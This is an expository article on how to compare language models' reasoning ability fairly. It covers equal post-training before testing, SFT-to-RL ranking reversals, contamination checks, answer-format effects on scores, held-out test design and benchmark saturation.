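Wang and Heckel used this method for the comparison mentioned earlier, in which models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost almost all of their average 27-point lead. Developers had trained most of those models with reinforcement learning, and the base model ended up beating several of them. The same happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

The 27-point figure overstates the starting gap because it comes from scores published in different papers with different test setups. The problem is clearest in a smaller comparison between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning.

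| Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after the same training | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A model that can reach 40% after this training started with more mathematical ability than a score of 0.6% suggests. Its answers were probably in a form that the grader couldn't read. Oat-Zero-3B's scores fell after further training, which may mean Wang and Heckel's test setup suited it less well than its developers' setup did.

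The second stage rewards a model for matching its own most common answer, which also helps explain why the leads shrank. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts, with its wrong answers spread over many values, while its fine-tuned version is right 80% of the time. The correct answer wins nearly every vote for both models, so both should end up close to 100%. If a model's most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. The final score should therefore be close to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was already right, plus any gain from learning on one question that helps with another.

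That share doesn't account for how often the model gave the right answer before, which is the main thing RLVR improves. The vanished lead is good evidence that most of the fine-tuned versions had become more reliable on questions where the base model already leaned towards the right answer. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up when given more attempts. However, the difference between 40% and 80% matters to someone who uses the models as released.

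DeepSeek-R1-Distill was the exception and kept its advantage over the base model. The test may understate that advantage, because it limited every answer to 3,072 tokens and distilled models tend to write long solutions. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task provides. But DeepSeek had trained the model on about 800,000 of R1's responses, and a few hundred steps of practice might not prepare the base model equally well. If so, some of the remaining lead would still come from familiarity.

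### Whether equal training reveals ability or adds it

Someone who thinks post-training adds real ability can object that the base model caught up by learning what its descendants had already learned. If two students start out equal and only one takes a course, that student's lead is real, even if the other later takes the course and catches up. Train-before-test compares how well models can perform after a certain amount of further training, so Zhang and colleagues describe it as a measure of potential and recommend keeping direct evaluation for judging a model as it is.

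The objection is strongest when the shared training is large. In the 61-model study, models could practise on up to 50,000 labelled questions, enough to teach some of them a good deal. The objection is weaker against Wang and Heckel's method, which supplies one correct answer and no worked solutions. The base model has to learn anything else from its own attempts, and it makes about 38,000 of these in the second stage without correction from a teacher.

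Training on the test questions could also teach a model the answers to those particular questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not merely fitted the questions they practised. This doesn't show that they learned only the format, since getting better at mathematics would also raise their scores on the other half.

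The check also used an easier case, MATH-500, and a learning rate one-fifth as high as in the main experiment. Over the main experiment's 300 steps of four questions each, a model trains on each MATH-500 question two or three times, but on each of the 60 AIME questions about 20 times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete many MATH-500 questions from memory, so majority voting may have helped it recall answers, much as random rewards may have done. The Llama comparison is more reassuring on this point, because the Llama model that Wu and colleagues tested showed little sign of having memorized the questions.

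Qu proposes measurements that could help separate the two explanations. Before training, the tester measures how often the base model solves the whole problem across many attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when given only that step.

| Whole solutions in many attempts | Individual steps | What later training probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Reliable | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
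| Rare | Reliable | Teaches the model to combine steps, if it ever gets a reward |
| Rare | Unreliable | Has to supply missing skills first |
| Common | Unreliable | Unclear: the model may have memorized answers or be using another method |

In the first case, equal training should raise pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k. If both rise and the model could already do the individual steps, the training has probably taught it to combine them. The last case is a warning sign of contamination, but it may also mean that the tester divided the problem into the wrong steps. Qu treats these cases as points on a continuous scale, and the boundaries between them depend on the task and on how many attempts the tester can make.

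### Cost and access

Giving every model equal training takes far longer than running an ordinary test. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes for direct evaluation, about two hours for their method and over ten hours for supervised fine-tuning on a large mathematics set. Zhang and colleagues argue that rankings carry over better after equal training, so testers need fewer benchmarks. That reduction is smaller for models of similar size, where the rankings still disagree. Majority voting also works poorly for programming, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

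Access is a larger obstacle, as it is for tests of base models, because some commercial developers do not easily allow outsiders to train their models. The evidence also comes from small models, with up to 14 billion parameters in the 61-model study and 7 billion in the Qwen2.5-Math comparison, so it does not show whether short training would close the gaps between leading models, which have already had much more post-training.

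### The same reinforcement learning from different starting points

Developers often choose the fine-tuned version with the highest score as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether that version still leads afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base in many different ways, then gave all versions of each model the same GRPO training. They scored the models on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging 64 attempts at each question. The experiments took over a million GPU hours.

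The version with the higher score after fine-tuning often ended up behind:

- **Repeated examples.** On MATH-500, Llama versions trained on varied examples without repetition started 5 points behind versions that had repeated a smaller set. After reinforcement learning they were 5.9 points ahead.
- **Short examples.** Llama improved faster when it trained on the shortest solutions, which resemble what it would write anyway, but its final score was significantly lower than with randomly chosen solutions.
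- **Skipping fine-tuning.** Repeated fine-tuning substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score, yet the model did worse after reinforcement learning than if it had gone there directly from the base.

In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples gave a better final result than one pass over all of them. For Mistral, the score after fine-tuning kept rising for up to four passes, but the final result stopped improving after two.

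A large lead can also shrink to almost nothing. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. They scored 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 before reinforcement learning and 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 after it, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 15.8 points to 1.5. In software security, *From SFT to RL* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned for five passes did 9.1% worse after GRPO than one fine-tuned for three.

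Kang and colleagues suggest that too much fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions a model tries, which leaves GRPO fewer differences to learn from.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar reversals on newly generated logic puzzles, so leaked questions cannot be the cause. They kept the examples the same and changed only how strongly the model learned from each token. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method that scored best after fine-tuning scored worst after reinforcement learning.

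The paper's method gives less weight to parts of the teacher's solution that the student would be unlikely to continue in the same way. On a second set of puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% after GRPO with this method, 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, and 2.8% with GRPO alone. The base model and the reinforcement learning were the same each time, so a tester who used only ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO would have badly underestimated what this model could do.

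The same recipe can put a smaller model ahead of a larger one from the same family. After ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39% on mathematics benchmarks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 35%. This result is not enough to conclude that the smaller model has the better base, because equal training is a fair comparison only if it suits both models about equally well. A tester should try more than one recipe before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

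### What predicts the result after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that predict the final result better than the score after fine-tuning. The two measurements were pass@64 and held-out loss, which measures how well the model predicts worked solutions it did not see in fine-tuning. When a model trains on the same examples many times, its benchmark score can keep rising while its held-out loss gets worse, a sign that it is memorizing the examples.

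The table shows each measurement's rank correlation with the versions' scores after reinforcement learning. A value of 1 would mean the measurement ranked the versions in the same order as those scores.

| What differed between versions | Model | Score after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
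| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is not a fair way to compare versions trained on different kinds of examples, because a model will predict the held-out solutions better if its training examples resembled them.

The score after fine-tuning was still a fair guide, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but it was much worse at predicting a version's final score. Among the Mistral versions that differed in examples and passes, it explained only about 29% of the variation, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 79% for held-out loss. Each row of the table covers only 10 to 17 versions, so small differences between the correlations mean little. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3-4B, the model for which the score after fine-tuning had been least informative, out of these calculations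 because its versions finished so close together.

The success of pass@64 supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. However, each comparison used versions of a single starting model, so the result does not show that pass@64 can rank different base models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that even among versions of one model, pass@k at large k did not always give the correct order when the versions differed in how they had learned from the examples.

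A model may also need some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can reveal its ability. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy after fine-tuning and accuracy after GRPO, but every fine-tuned version finished ahead of the one with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on just eight examples with corrupted reasoning raised the final accuracy from 35.0% to 69.3%. These examples could hardly have taught the model to reason correctly, so they probably helped by showing it the answer format. If a tester applied GRPO alone to this model and to a rival that already used that format, the comparison would be unfair even though both received the same training.

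## Whether a lead carries over to kinds of task not trained on

Even if a model keeps its lead after the others get the same training on a task, it may be better only at that kind of task. To check, testers give the models questions that are less and less like their training data. The table shows four levels of similarity for models trained on grade-school arithmetic.

| Test | Example | What a drop suggests | What else could cause it |
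|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Freshly written word problems | The model memorized some old questions | The new questions are harder |
| The same problems, reworded or renumbered | Different names and amounts | It relies on the original wording or numbers | Harder arithmetic, or chance in a small sample |
| Harder or counterfactual versions | An extra condition, or a changed rule of arithmetic | Its method does not reach beyond the practised form | The questions are harder for any solver |
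| A task family absent from the training data | Planning a delivery route | The gain was specific to the practised tasks | An unfamiliar answer format, or missing knowledge |

If a model scores as well on new questions of the same kind as on the original benchmark, its score probably does not come from memorized answers, but it could still come from training on similar problems.

### New questions of the same kind

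Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, all written by people without help from a language model. To match GSM8K's difficulty, they asked for problems with the same numbers of steps and dropped some so that the answers would be of similar size. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems.

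The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. On tests of this size, the scores of a model that gets around 80% could differ by up to about 3 points by chance. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to drop more, as expected if they had memorized some of it.

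A model could show a drop and still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. They doubt that the company kept the test out of only its largest model's training data, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test.

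Contests provide new questions every year. MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on them soon after each contest. The table shows some results from its May 2026 report, *Beyond Benchmarks*. USAMO is an American olympiad that requires full proofs. ArXivMath has questions whose answers come from recent research papers, and BrokenArXiv measures how often a model avoids claiming to prove a false statement.

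| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT, a similar contest, so neither can separate the leading models any more. Its strength is not limited to short answers. A year earlier, the best model available before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on that contest. But OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card in April 2026, after all three contests, so the dates alone do not rule out that it had seen the questions.

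*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that open models trail closed ones by more on tasks other than final answers. DeepSeek-v4-Pro is 16 points behind GPT-5.5 on final answers and 38 behind on USAMO, which tests proofs. But the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 also does worse on USAMO than its final-answer score would suggest. It beats DeepSeek-v4-Pro by 2 points on final answers and loses to it by 14 on USAMO. Two models with nearly equal final-answer scores can therefore differ considerably at writing proofs, although USAMO has only six problems and the MathArena team warns against ranking models by such small contests.

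### When training on the test itself gives no advantage

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether new questions of the same kind are still a useful test of generalization after reinforcement learning. They took Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through instruction tuning and trained two copies of each with GRPO. One copy practised a benchmark's training questions. The other, which they call the oracle, practised the test questions themselves. Both then took the test, and the Oracle Performance Gap is the oracle's lead as a share of its own score:

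OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model involve DeepScaler, a collection of competition mathematics, and HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
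| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The oracle's score is meant as a ceiling on what this kind of training can achieve on the test. If ordinary training already reaches that ceiling, the test requires only what can be learned from the training questions. A model that learned a general method could then get the same score as one that learned habits suited only to this type of question. The gap between ordinary training and the oracle was also small for Llama-3-8B, for another reinforcement learning algorithm and for three reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics.

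A gap may also be small because the oracle is weak. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only whether each attempt was right, so five passes over the test questions may not teach it the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same MATH questions did produce a gap of 35%, so the size of the gap depends on the training method as well as the benchmark. One problem with this comparison is that fine-tuning made the models worse. Even the model fine-tuned on the MATH test questions scored 64.2, down from 68.8.

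Chen and colleagues also found that training on a tenth of the MATH training questions produced almost the full gain, raising the score to 73.6. This looks more like quick adjustment to the task than learning much new mathematics, and it fits the results of equal training described above.

### Changed, harder and counterfactual problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They made harder versions by adding one or two conditions. In another version, they added a remark that doesn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. The table shows 5 of the 25 models tested.

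| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

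The drop in scores when names and numbers change is weak evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, though people often cite the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues for that claim. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the study's statistical test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) because it treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. For a model that is right 88% of the time, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the objection but concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

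The drops from added conditions are too large to be due to chance. Some drop is normal because a longer problem gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. If Phi-3.5-mini made errors at a constant rate per step, and the original problems took four steps, two more steps would lower its score from 88% to about 83%, but it fell to 44.8%. The added conditions may also be harder than the original steps, in which case part of the extra drop is unrelated to how the model learned.

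Gemma2-9B was 8 points behind GPT-4o on the original questions and 46 points behind when two more conditions were added to them, so the original benchmark showed only a small part of the difference between the models. The scores on questions with irrelevant remarks are harder to interpret. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a careful reader might assume that the plan matters.

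All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which repeated the test on newer models in 2026, criticizes the continued citing of the old results without such a follow-up.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the same models that showed almost no Oracle Performance Gap did less well on three harder tests:

- **Distance.** The researchers trained on 2,000 problems with similar meanings and tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distance from them. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the nearest group, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3, and lost 2.5 on the furthest. The loss amounts to two problems, so the steady decline is better evidence than the loss itself.
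- **Difficulty.** They trained separate copies on one of five levels of difficulty. The copies of the larger model had nearly equal average scores, from 78.6 to 80.1, but on the hardest problems they ranged from 52.0 to 64.0. The best of them had practised those very problems. On separate hard problems, the copies trained on the easiest and hardest levels scored 50.0 and 52.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model the difference was larger, 32.5 against 47.5.
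- **Counterfactual rules.** They rewrote MATH problems to include a false rule, such as doing subtraction before multiplication, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the rule. The larger model's score was 41.2, compared with 74.8 on ordinary problems.

In the counterfactual test, the model often applied the usual rule from memory. Chen and colleagues report no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so the test does not show whether that training strengthened the habit. Three doctoral students checked a sample of the problems and judged about 5% of them unsolvable.

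### From mathematics to other subjects

The most demanding test uses a kind of task absent from the training data. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on math, using the same set of about 47,000 problems. They fine-tuned one copy on solutions written by a larger Qwen model and trained the other with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They then tested both on other tasks.

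| Benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

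On MATH-500 the two copies are within 3 points of each other, but on IFEval they are almost 28 points apart. The damage from fine-tuning would not have shown up in mathematics scores alone. In an audit of more than 20 released models, those trained by reinforcement learning also tended to keep more of their other abilities. The released models also differ in data and size, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause.

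Huan and colleagues summarize such results in a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The index is easy to distort because it uses relative gains, which are improvements divided by the base model's score. On the non-mathematical reasoning tasks, the copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6. A third copy, fine-tuned on short solutions, had an index of 741.5, although its average score on those tasks was lower. Its index was high because its gain in mathematics, which the index divides by, was small, and because its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Its average relative gain on the other non-mathematical reasoning tasks was slightly negative.

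All three copies reached 65 to 70 on ACPBench from the same very low start, probably because the base model gave answers that the scoring program could not read and any of the three kinds of training fixed this. Format may also explain the score of 2.3 on HaluEval, where answers are normally yes or no, so a model that guessed in the right format would score far higher. The programming results are harder to explain this way, since reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised that score by 10.9 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 7.8.

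### Apparent transfer from answer format

Format can have a large effect on such gains. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect without training any models, by scoring the same answers twice. Many answer extractors, the programs that find the final answer in a model's text, look first, or only, inside a "boxed" marker, which models learn to use during mathematics training. Asked a school physics question, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credited only the second.

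On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, that extractor showed a gain of 30.6 points from reinforcement learning. Lyu's own extractor, which accepts an answer stated in the box or in the text, found a gain of 9.8. The format share is the part of the gain that disappears:

format share = (gain with the public extractor − gain with Lyu's extractor) / gain with the public extractor

In this example, the share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%. The study's main figure, 82%, comes from pooling 46 such comparisons. They use four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics, tested on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge). The pool includes only comparisons in which an extractor copied from public code showed a clear gain and Lyu's extractor could read enough of both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5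 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's.

The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the published gains came from format. Lyu generated new answers with different prompts, and most of the measured gain came from extractors that look in the box first, which their developers do not use on these three benchmarks. The figure changes with the choices made:

| Change | Format share |
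|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Language models read the answers in place of Lyu's extractor | 77% |
| Include every comparison with a gain or loss | 75% |
| Count only an extractor that also reads letters in the text | 56% |
| Use a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe | 2% |

The larger base model already put its answers in boxes when asked, so it had little left to learn about format from reinforcement learning. With only one pair of models, we can't tell whether size or the training recipe made the difference. Lyu's result is still a strong reason to doubt any small model's gain on a new multiple-choice task if it was measured with only one answer extractor. Lyu found 17 published results of this kind, and at least 13 relied on answers extracted from generated text.

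### How to design a held-out test

To test whether model A's lead over model B carries over, a tester should first choose held-out tasks of similar difficulty to the benchmark. The GSM1k team's checks with human solvers are a good example of how to do this. Difficulty can't be matched exactly across task families, so for a different family it is better to choose tasks on which both models score well above chance and well below the maximum score.

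The tester should also state the answer format and give a few solved examples in the prompt, then score the saved answers with two extractors. If the gain differs a lot between the extractors, someone has to read a sample of the answers.

Testers should choose the tasks before seeing any results. A tester who tries ten task families and reports the two on which A did worst can make almost any model look narrow. Lyu followed this practice with the 32-billion-parameter pair, declaring before generating its answers that a format share below 40% would limit the main claim to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

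The quantity to report is the change in the lead, which compares two models much as the Inflation Score compares two versions of one model:

change in lead = (A − B on the held-out tasks) − (A − B on the benchmark)

If the held-out tasks are harder for both models, both lose points and the lead may not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A falls from 80 to 60, while B, which had no special preparation, falls from 70 to 58. A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2, so at most 8 of the 20 points A lost are evidence of a problem specific to A.

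Even this comparison can mislead when scores are near the ceiling. A model that falls from 95 to 90 doubles its errors, while one that falls from 70 to 55 makes 50% more. The first drop is a third the size of the second in points, but it is larger in log-odds (0.75 against 0.65).

The test also has to be large. With scores near 50% and 80 questions in each set, the margin of error on the change in lead is about 22 points if all four scores are independent. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes around 1,500 questions per set. Having both models answer the same questions helps reduce it, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

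### Private benchmarks

Keeping the questions secret seems an obvious way to preserve a held-out test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign that secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They studied 60 language benchmarks and called one saturated when its best models' scores were too close to tell apart. They measured this with

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

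S approaches 1 as the scores converge. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7. Private and public benchmarks of similar age did not differ meaningfully. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from privacy. Akhtar and colleagues also make a debatable choice in calculating the standard error for their index. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. On a 400-question test with top scores of 90% and 88%, S is 0.96 by their method and 0.44 if all 400 questions count. Counting every question changes the order of the benchmarks little, but fewer than one in five stay in the same saturation category.

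A benchmark can also saturate without its scores being inflated. The best models may converge on a private test because they have all mastered the task, even if secrecy has kept the answers out of their training data. But when the kind of task is familiar, developers can still train models on similar questions, which may be why secrecy seems to matter so little. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular new questions and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a benchmark.

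### What outsiders cannot know

A task family is "held out" only if the model was not trained on it, and for most models only the developer can check this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be certain why the leading models did well on GSM1k without seeing each model's training set. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, who could then train on them. The team thought this unlikely but kept a few problems back in case it happened.

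Controlled experiments have the same gap in pre-training. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3 only on mathematics, but they don't know how much programming Qwen3's pre-training included, so the gain in programming may have come from a skill the base model already had.

When a model's training data is published, as Olmo 3's is, a tester can search it for a kind of task before using that task to test the model. For other models, the best substitute is a kind of task invented after the model's release, with rules that nobody had written down before. Even then, the developer may have trained the model on something similar, and a closed model's next version may be trained on the new task.
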